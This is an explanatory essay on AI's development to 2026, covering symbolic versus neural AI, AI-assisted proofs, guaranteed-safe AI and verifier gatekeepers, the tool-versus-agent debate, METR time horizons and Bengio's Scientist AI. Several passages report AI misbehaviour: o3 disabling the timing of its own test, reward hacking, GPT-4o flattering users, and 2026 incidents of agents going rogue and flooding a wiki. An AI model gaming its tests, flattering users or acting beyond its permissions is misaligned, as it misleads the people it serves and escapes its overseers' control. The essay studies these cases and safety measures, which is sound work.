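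In December 2019 Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, in Montreal. Bengio agreed that existing networks were poor at deliberate reasoning and at coping with unfamiliar situations. But unlike Marcus, he thought networks could learn these abilities if they were designed and trained differently, and he didn't want to attach a classical rule-based system.

### Sutton and LeCun

The computer scientist Richard Sutton had published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", earlier that year. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the essay argued that researchers had repeatedly tried since the 1950s to give computers human insights about the world, but that methods relying on search, learning and a lot of computing power had worked better each time. In 2025 Sutton still thought adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a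 mistake".

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights and needs the error to change smoothly in response. An if-then rule jumps from one result to another, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

Both have criticised language models as a route to general AI, and neither was defending them. Most researchers in AAAI's 2025 survey were closer to Marcus's view and thought general AI would need to rely heavily on symbolic methods.

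### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Mathematics is a good test of the strong claim because it requires abstract reasoning and people can check the answers. It is also where symbolic AI should have its greatest advantage.

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which joined a language model to a symbolic engine. The engine used fixed rules to deduce everything it could from a diagram. But many proofs depend on drawing an extra point or line, and there are endless possibilities. When the engine could not finish a proof, the language model suggested an addition to the diagram, and the engine ran again. DeepMind had trained the model on 100 million examples made with symbolic methods. The combined system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, which are contests for the world's best secondary-school students. The best earlier program had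 solved 10.

AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, worked on other kinds of mathematics with Lean, a programming language in which people can write proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. AlphaProof's network generated a step, Lean either rejected it or returned what was left to prove, and a search procedure explored the most promising continuations. Reinforcement learning then made successful steps more likely. This avoided the difficulty with gradient descent, because training used only the results of Lean's checks and did not adjust anything inside Lean.

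AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total. A supporter of the strong claim could then reasonably say that the evidence favored it.

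### Gold medals in prose

A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The models read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said its model had no access to tools. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

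Hybrids still worked. The start-up Harmonic also solved five problems that summer with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. But a symbolic engine was no longer necessary. The companies may have used proof checkers to help train their models, which would be a real contribution from symbolic software, but the finished networks reasoned through the problems without a checker.

### The proofs of 2026

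On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released new results in mathematics and computer science by an internal model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 papers and expected mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas in them once they understood them. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure. The model might have written each proof in full before Lean, a symbolic proof checker, checked it, or the two might have worked back and forth. The complaint was fair, because dividing the credit between a network and a symbolic tool requires knowing how they worked together.

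On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already reduced this to 3/8.

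Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he chose the real setting in which to try them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude helped adapt a method from Stepanov's proof of a related result, from which their argument descends. Stepanov's proof depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested that a chain of operations called theta lifts could serve the same purpose, with √*X* links for a sum of length *X*.

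Claude and Alpöge also wrote out the whole argument in Lean, which took more than 17 million lines. No person could check that by reading it, so the checking fell to other programs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The statement is the correct one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
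- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib, in case someone had changed a definition along the way.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), the proof file was 61.6 gigabytes, and one of the checkers verified it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four criteria eight days before the proof appeared.

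These checkers were run on a finished proof, and none of its ideas came from them. Lean probably helped while Claude was writing the formal version, by flagging mistakes. Mathlib also supplied definitions and basic results that Claude could build on.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge, Lean and Mathlib. He pointed out that medicine and business have nothing like Mathlib, which took many contributors years to build, and that answers in those fields are much harder to verify. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which didn't lead to much else.

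He may be right that progress will be slower where nobody can check the answers, but he made a different argument in 2018. Neither an expert's guidance nor a library of theorems is symbolic machinery inside a network. Claude's suggestion about theta lifts was the kind of abstract step that a network couldn't take if the strong claim were true.

### Claude Code and the definition of a hybrid

Marcus had claimed a larger victory earlier in 2026, after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a central file with 3,167 lines of ordinary code, including 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He says the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it instantly. He argues that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and calls this "massive vindication" of what he had been saying for 25 years.

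The obvious reply is that calling a program is different from having symbols built in. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes this distinction well in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, though he wasn't answering Marcus. His example is a language model that writes a one-line program to count the letter *r* in a word. The model and the program together can solve problems the model can't solve alone, and far more cheaply than a better model could. Brooker sees no conflict with Sutton, who objected to building in "how we think we think". A programming language is a general tool, and the model determines how it is used.

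Most of the improvement in programming agents came from better models. The research agent mini-SWE-agent has a core of about 100 lines of Python and gives the model little more than a command line. By late 2025, leading models were using it to fix more than 70% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. GPT-3 would presumably have fixed almost none with the same code. Claude Code's hundreds of branches are therefore unlikely to be the main reason it works.

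Marcus also counts any system that runs code as partly symbolic. Claude Code is partly symbolic by that definition, and hardly anyone disputes this.

### Which claim survived

The evidence has settled the question against the strong claim that neural networks would fail at abstract reasoning without built-in symbols. Language models have passed several of the tests that the claim's supporters chose. In 2012 Marcus expected deep learning to have trouble with ideas like "sibling" and "identical to". By 2020 GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. But Marcus rarely stated the claim in its strongest form, and he qualified nine of the ten limits he listed in 2018 with "thus far".

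His defenders have two good replies. One is that a network trained on most of the internet has seen examples of nearly everything, so it may still only be filling in gaps between them. But nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and if finding one counts as filling in a gap, it is hard to think of a discovery that wouldn't.

Language models may also have learned symbolic machinery of their own. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They do this for tokens of any kind, which is close to the copying that the 1997 networks couldn't learn. Marcus was therefore probably right that reasoning requires something like variables. The mistake was to think that people would have to build them in, although the design of modern networks makes this kind of copying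 much easier to learn.

The weak claim is settled in Marcus's favour. Agents use programs constantly, and for long, exact tasks they should. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish the ten-disc puzzle without a mistake only 36% of the time. A short program gets every move right for any number of discs. Because small error rates compound over many moves, a model's failure on a large puzzle doesn't show that it lacks the rule.

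It is still unclear whether closer combinations would be even better. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports a Tufts University study in which robots solved a version of the puzzle. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, a version the hybrid hadn't seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems failed every time. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for this puzzle, and Marcus acknowledges that a general-purpose system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

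### Plans that needed readable symbols

Some safety plans assumed that advanced AI would have a core of readable symbols, so that engineers could look up the system's beliefs and goals, as the designers of a seed AI had hoped to do. In 2023 the company Conjecture proposed a newer version called cognitive emulation, which would build powerful AI from parts that reason in steps people can follow. These plans lost their best practical argument when ordinary neural networks learned to reason. If reasoning had required symbols, companies would have had to add them anyway, which might have made their systems easier to read. Now developers have to pursue readability for its own sake and perhaps accept a weaker system.

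Symbols are also harder to read than these plans assumed. Marcus himself calls the symbolic code in Claude Code "a mess", and the important decisions still happen in the network that code runs. Every line of the Riemann proof is symbolic, yet Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof still lacks a complete human explanation.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested a way around the problem in 2023. Developers would train a network as usual, then use AI to extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they could verify. This plan doesn't depend on the strong claim. In 2024 Tegmark's group did this for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, which is a real result, but the tasks were far simpler than what a language model does.

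Other plans assume that only hybrids can be trusted. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls hybrids the most promising path for applications that need explanations and trustworthiness. This could still be true, but being a hybrid isn't enough to make a system trustworthy. If an agent that runs code counts as a hybrid, then o3 was one when it disabled the timing of its own test. Marcus himself says that Claude Code still can't be trusted, and that combining networks with symbols is only the first step in the programme he set out in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020).

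### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, proposed using mathematical proof to control AI systems without having to understand how they work internally. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

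Suppose a company wants an AI to run part of a power grid. The world model would cover the physics of the grid and the likely range of demand. The specification might be that the AI must not raise the yearly chance of a blackout by more than one in a million, compared with doing nothing. The AI would have to supply a proof that its control program stays within that limit, and the verifier would reject the program if the proof had a gap.

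The plan works with any kind of AI, so the failure of the strong claim did not undermine it. It depends on other assumptions. Someone has to write a world model that is accurate enough and a specification that covers what people care about. Proofs have to become much easier to produce, and the hope was that AI would make them so. The companies with the most capable AI also have to agree to use it this way.

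Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

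In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million training specialised AI to write the necessary models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of these abilities anyway. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the teams that applied. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

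It also gave up much of the gatekeeper plan. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had also falsified the related hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on making society more resilient to AI that others have already released.

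This new justification does well on the check proposed earlier. AI is making cyberattacks easier, so someone who had never heard of gatekeepers could still want to pay for provably secure software.

### Do cheap proofs revive the approach?

For software, they very probably do. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Its original proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took many person-years. The American defence research agency DARPA later used seL4 in a helicopter, and it withstood a sustained effort to break in. Hardly anyone copied the method, because proofs became far more expensive as programs grew. Claude and Alpöge's proof is more than 80 times as long as seL4's, and they finished it within weeks of the October results it drew on. Lines of mathematics and lines of software proof aren't directly comparable, but AI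 can now do the work that made verification too expensive.

Proofs are also useful for training and supervising AI. A model can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple expects this to make reward hacking much harder.

Even with a proof, a model can exploit a bad specification. For example, if the specification requires only that a firewall never let an attacker through, a firewall that blocks all traffic provably meets it. Ammann accepts that as machines write more of the proofs, trust has to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of ARIA's programme now aims to help people examine these.

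This is why the Riemann proof is only partly encouraging for the larger plan. The hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and experts had agreed on the wording before anyone tried to prove it in Lean. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this AI won't seriously harm people", or a mathematical model of the world in which to prove it. A mathematical model can also leave out something important. Bird and Layzell's circuit ran on a real board, and a flawless proof about a model of that board could still have missed that the circuit was acting as a radio.

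*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that verification has another limit: any fixed verifier can't certify some safe cases because they are too complex. It recommends that an AI attach a separate proof to each output. A verifier that can't certify a safe action will only block it, so this limit matters less for safety than it may seem to. But a gatekeeper that often blocked useful actions would cost companies money and tempt them to bypass it.

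Faster AI progress made proofs easy to produce years earlier than ARIA had expected, but it also left much less time to persuade anyone to require them. ARIA's new version of the plan has its own critical assumption, which Ammann states openly. Nobody has to blindly trust the machines that write the proofs, but how much the machines help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and ARIA is watching whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

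## 2012–2026: Would AI stay a tool, or become an agent?

The gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan would have checked an AI's actions before letting them through. An older and simpler proposal was to build AI that takes no actions. It would answer questions and suggest plans, and people would decide what to do. In 2012 that seemed a natural extension of search engines and route planners. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling agents that write and run code, browse the web and work for hours without asking anyone.

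### Google Maps as a picture of general AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. One part, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't trying to get anyone to take the route, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

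Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step procedures that both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what *A* would probably cause and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out *A*. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky thought was true of most or all modern software. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will work.

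A tool would have no goals to contain, unlike an "oracle", which writers at the time usually imagined as an agent locked in a box. A tool might even help so much in working out how to build a benevolent AI that MIRI's earlier work on the subject would be unnecessary.

Karnofsky also answered people who thought general AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could take part in self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds. Others thought a tool would have to act to collect data, but he said it could take its data as given and recommend collecting more.

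The third objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to stop and apply MIRI's theory either. This objection turned out to matter most. He had pictured someone reckless releasing an agent, but ordinary companies added autonomy gradually, because customers wanted it and each addition looked reasonable.

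### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the following month. He argued first that Karnofsky's two-step description left out most of the work. Google Maps can search a road network by well-understood methods, but nobody can list every possible plan for curing cancer. A program would have to invent the plans, and designing it would take much the same skills as designing an agent.

He also thought advice could be dangerous. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. People would have to take such advice on trust, or build a program that chose its explanations partly by their effect on the listener, which is uncomfortably close to manipulation. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient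 commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Finally, he denied that software usually waits for human approval. Cars apply stability control without waiting for the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers involve a person when that person's advice is worth the delay, but often it isn't.

This last argument has held up best. The worry about advice also has some support, from a model that was only talking to people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, after its training gave too much weight to their immediate approval. But Yudkowsky's first argument assumed that somebody would design the planner, and the companies trained one instead.

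### Gwern's two arguments

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the fullest case against tool AI in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share *h* of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster.

Suppose an AI works for nine minutes and then waits one minute for a person's approval. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its work takes 5.4 seconds, and the job takes 65.4 seconds instead of ten minutes. Removing the person would have saved 10% of the time at the start, but now it would save 92% and make the job twelve times faster. So the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves, even if they still catch some mistakes.

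They may also catch fewer of them. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computer proposed moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

The other argument is that a system can often learn from far less data if it chooses the data itself. For example, a system might have to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only ten if it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining range each time. AlphaGo surpassed the best human players only after it had played against itself.

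Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, while the case for tools was about safety.

Language models made the learning argument look weaker for a while, because they learned so much from a fixed collection of text. More careful defenders of tools accepted that people would build agents, but argued that nearly all the intelligence would come from a large, passive predictor with a light adapter on top. That was a fair description of InstructGPT, which needed little training beyond GPT-3's. But it was less reassuring about safety, because a small adapter can be enough to put everything the predictor has learned to use.

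### Drexler's AI services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different route to safety in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected people to automate work through a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Each service would do a specific job with limited time and resources, and then stop. Services would also develop new AI, so progress could become very fast without any single system pursuing its own goals. For a large project, some services would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose among them.

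Drexler claimed that society could get nearly all the benefits of very advanced AI without giving broad, open-ended goals to one system. He didn't deny that agents are useful.

Much of this resembles how companies use AI now. They pay for particular jobs, have models review each other's work, and run many copies at once. But Drexler expected mostly specialised systems to provide the services, and in practice the same general model usually provides all of them, because training it on one kind of work helps with others. This weakens the safety case. A program trained only to translate can't break into a bank, because it never learned how. When a general model does the translating, only its training, instructions and permissions prevent a break-in. The jobs have also become longer, and a service that works for a day with its own computer is an agent by any ordinary definition.

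### Simulators and predictors

Another hope came from language models themselves, because the most general AI yet built didn't appear to have the one fixed goal that people had spent years worrying about. *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus, argued that GPT-3 was more like a simulator that could run many different characters, rather than a tool or an agent in the old sense. Given the start of a detective story, it would write the detective's plans as readily as the murderer's, and neither character's goals belonged to the network.

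In February 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues turned this view into a plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. If a model only predicts, developers could describe a situation in which somebody has written something useful and have the model predict the text. For example, they might have it predict a paper by excellent alignment researchers who had been given many years to work.

The main danger was that the model might predict what a dangerous AI would write instead of what a person would. Suppose that, in the situation described, dangerous AI systems write one alignment paper in a hundred and people write the rest, but the AI systems are a hundred times likelier to produce a paper as brilliant as the one requested. Then the odds are 100 to 99 that the author is a dangerous AI, and a good predictor would write what that AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advised asking only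 for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing worlds where powerful AI was unlikely, for instance because something had halted its development. They also worried about predictions that come true because people act on them.

The plan depended on the model remaining a predictor. Its proponents knew this was uncertain, and discussed whether RLHF merely selects one of the characters the network can simulate or gives the network aims. Long reinforcement learning runs have since moved the leading models much further from pure prediction. The simulator view still explains some of their behaviour, such as Anthropic's finding that telling a model in the training prompt that it may cheat reduced its wider misbehaviour. But trying the plan now would mean stopping after pretraining and giving up most of what makes these models useful.

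### The verdict of 2023

In April 2023, eleven years into the argument, West (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison replied that both sides were "fairly wrong". Addison said AI had become more general than the tool camp expected, but was also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had thought such general ability would require agency.

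This was a reasonable description of April 2023. GPT-4 was less than four weeks old, and its testers had needed to coax it through simple sequences of actions. But it was too early to judge the forecasts. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about what general AI would be like, and neither had given a date, so the products on sale that spring couldn't show who was right. Addison partly recognised this, and wrote that AI would probably still become agentic.

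The narrower question of whether general ability requires agency could be answered. It does not, since GPT-4 passed law exams while being very poor at pursuing a goal. Karnofsky deserves credit for getting this right, because he had objected to MIRI's habit of assuming that any general AI would be an agent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave a better answer in the same discussion because his could be tested by a set date. He thought AI was heading towards agents by default and that "coordination is needed to not build agents". He said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people, for some reason other than coordination. Agents that finish day-long tasks have already met that test, more than a year before the deadline. A commenter on LessWrong,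 another forum where West's question was posted, also thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning language models into agents as fast as they could.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers first train the model to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. They then describe some tools, such as a command line, in the model's input and specify how to request them. Suppose a user wants to know why a program crashes. The model writes a request to run the program's tests. The scaffolding recognises the request, runs the tests and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and writes another request, perhaps to open a file. This loop continues until the model writes that it has finished.

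A person can read the model's request as advice, or a computer can execute it as an action. Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculation from execution. He had hoped this would make tools easy to build, but it also makes it very easy to turn a tool into an agent, which takes about a hundred lines of code.

Early agent loops worked badly. In spring 2023 thousands of people tried AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop, and it often repeated the same steps without making progress. Published text contains few records of somebody trying a command, reading the error and trying something better, so pretraining gives a model little practice at this.

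Models practice acting as agents through reinforcement learning. The training works as it does for reasoning models, except that each attempt is a whole task in a test environment. Because the reward depends on how the task ends, the model learns to notice its mistakes and recover from them. It can also learn reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by the reasoning model o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 failed that way only twice. But o1 abandoned the task too early 16 times, twice as often as GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1's failures came on harder tasks.

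Long tasks also weaken Karnofsky's separation in a way he didn't discuss. His tool calculated a complete plan from fixed data, and the user could read it before anything happened. An agent looking for a fault can't choose its fifth step until it has seen the result of the fourth, so a person can approve each step but never has a complete plan to review in advance.

### Time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time skilled people need. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, took a person about a second. One of the longest was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent over 2,500 hours in total attempting the tasks. Each AI model then tried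 each task about eight times.

For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its time horizon. Horizons measured at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If they were five times shorter, β would be about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

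A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

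Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for the best model in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Over those 20 months, the horizon had doubled about every 4.2 months. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about seven hours.

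This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so METR had to add harder tasks. METR itself estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from one hour, that rate would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours, so the two figures evidently don't fit a single growth curve. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

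Doublings may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore easily be 12 or 60 hours, but progress would still be much faster than the seven-month trend.

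### Judgement and ordinary work

METR can test most of these tasks automatically, and models do worse where it can't. In one new task, models had to design evaluations that METR could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On the design task, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

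*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Part of this gap may arise because METR measures tasks by how long they take its testers, who start without knowing the project, like new contractors. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same were true at Google, a 41-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and eightfold. That would still be a real shortfall, and multiplying METR's horizon by the number of jobs in an economy gives an answer that is far too high.

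These disputes matter less for the question of tools and agents, because even the lower figures describe systems that carry out work for people. Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default has failed by the tests for a settled question. His claims that a general tool is possible, and that it would be safer than an agent, remain open.

### Plans that assumed a tool

The simplest plan was to rely on advice-only AI as the normal case and treat agents as a special danger. Its supporters could focus on making the advice clear and accurate, and a person would decide whether to act on each suggestion. Many products still ask for approval before an agent does something risky. But if an agent takes a thousand actions on a job and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the review takes nearly three hours. Users therefore have a strong reason to approve whole categories of action in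 advance, and once they do, they are supervising an agent rather than using a tool.

A second group of plans would have kept advanced AI off the internet. People debated whether a clever enough AI could persuade someone to release it, and few expected developers to connect it themselves before it became dangerous. OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the web in 2023, and a programming agent can do much less without web access. Isolation is still useful for testing new models and for work where a leak would be disastrous, but most AI no longer runs that way.

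Rules written for chatbots have a different weakness, which is that they mostly cover what a model tells its user. A developer can train a model to refuse to answer dangerous questions, and a law can require a company to tell people that they're talking to a machine. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots also requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. These rules still make sense for conversations, but they don't help much when an agent harms someone who never spoke to it, or when its actions are permissible individually but not in combination. Rules for agents have to cover what an agent may access, who can stop it, what records it leaves, and who pays for the damage.

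### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

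OpenAI disclosed six more incidents that month. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it also introduced a new internal process for raising safety problems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the new framework. Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. By then it had published 19 cases.

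Companies other than OpenAI have had such cases too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. These counts can't show which company's agents are safest, because a company that looks harder and publishes more will have a longer list, and nobody has published how many jobs went well.

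The incidents show how far practice has moved from the tool Karnofsky described, though they don't show that the agents had long-term plans of their own. His tool would have displayed its proposed action and waited, so a person would have seen a serious mistake before it happened. But a company can take months to learn what its agents did to someone else's software.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants people to deliberately build AI that is not an agent. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", and that June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would form theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals in the world, and it would give probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

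Scientist AI also differs from the predictors that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. A language model learns what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. Bengio wants a system that treats the fact that somebody wrote a statement as an observation to explain, and separately estimates whether the statement is true.

The proposed uses include scientific research and guarding other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm by averaging over its theories:

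P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose a theory with a probability of 90% implies that the action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 10% implies a 5% chance. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.59%. If the limit is 0.5%, the guard blocks the action, whereas a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

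This would need several things that nobody has yet shown at the scale of the leading models. There are too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate their average. The approximation must stay accurate when a capable agent proposes unusual actions, since an agent that searches widely enough may find one that the guard wrongly classifies as safe. The guard must also be fast and cheap enough for companies to use on every important action. Finally, training must produce a system that lacks goals, and researchers would need a way to check that it does.

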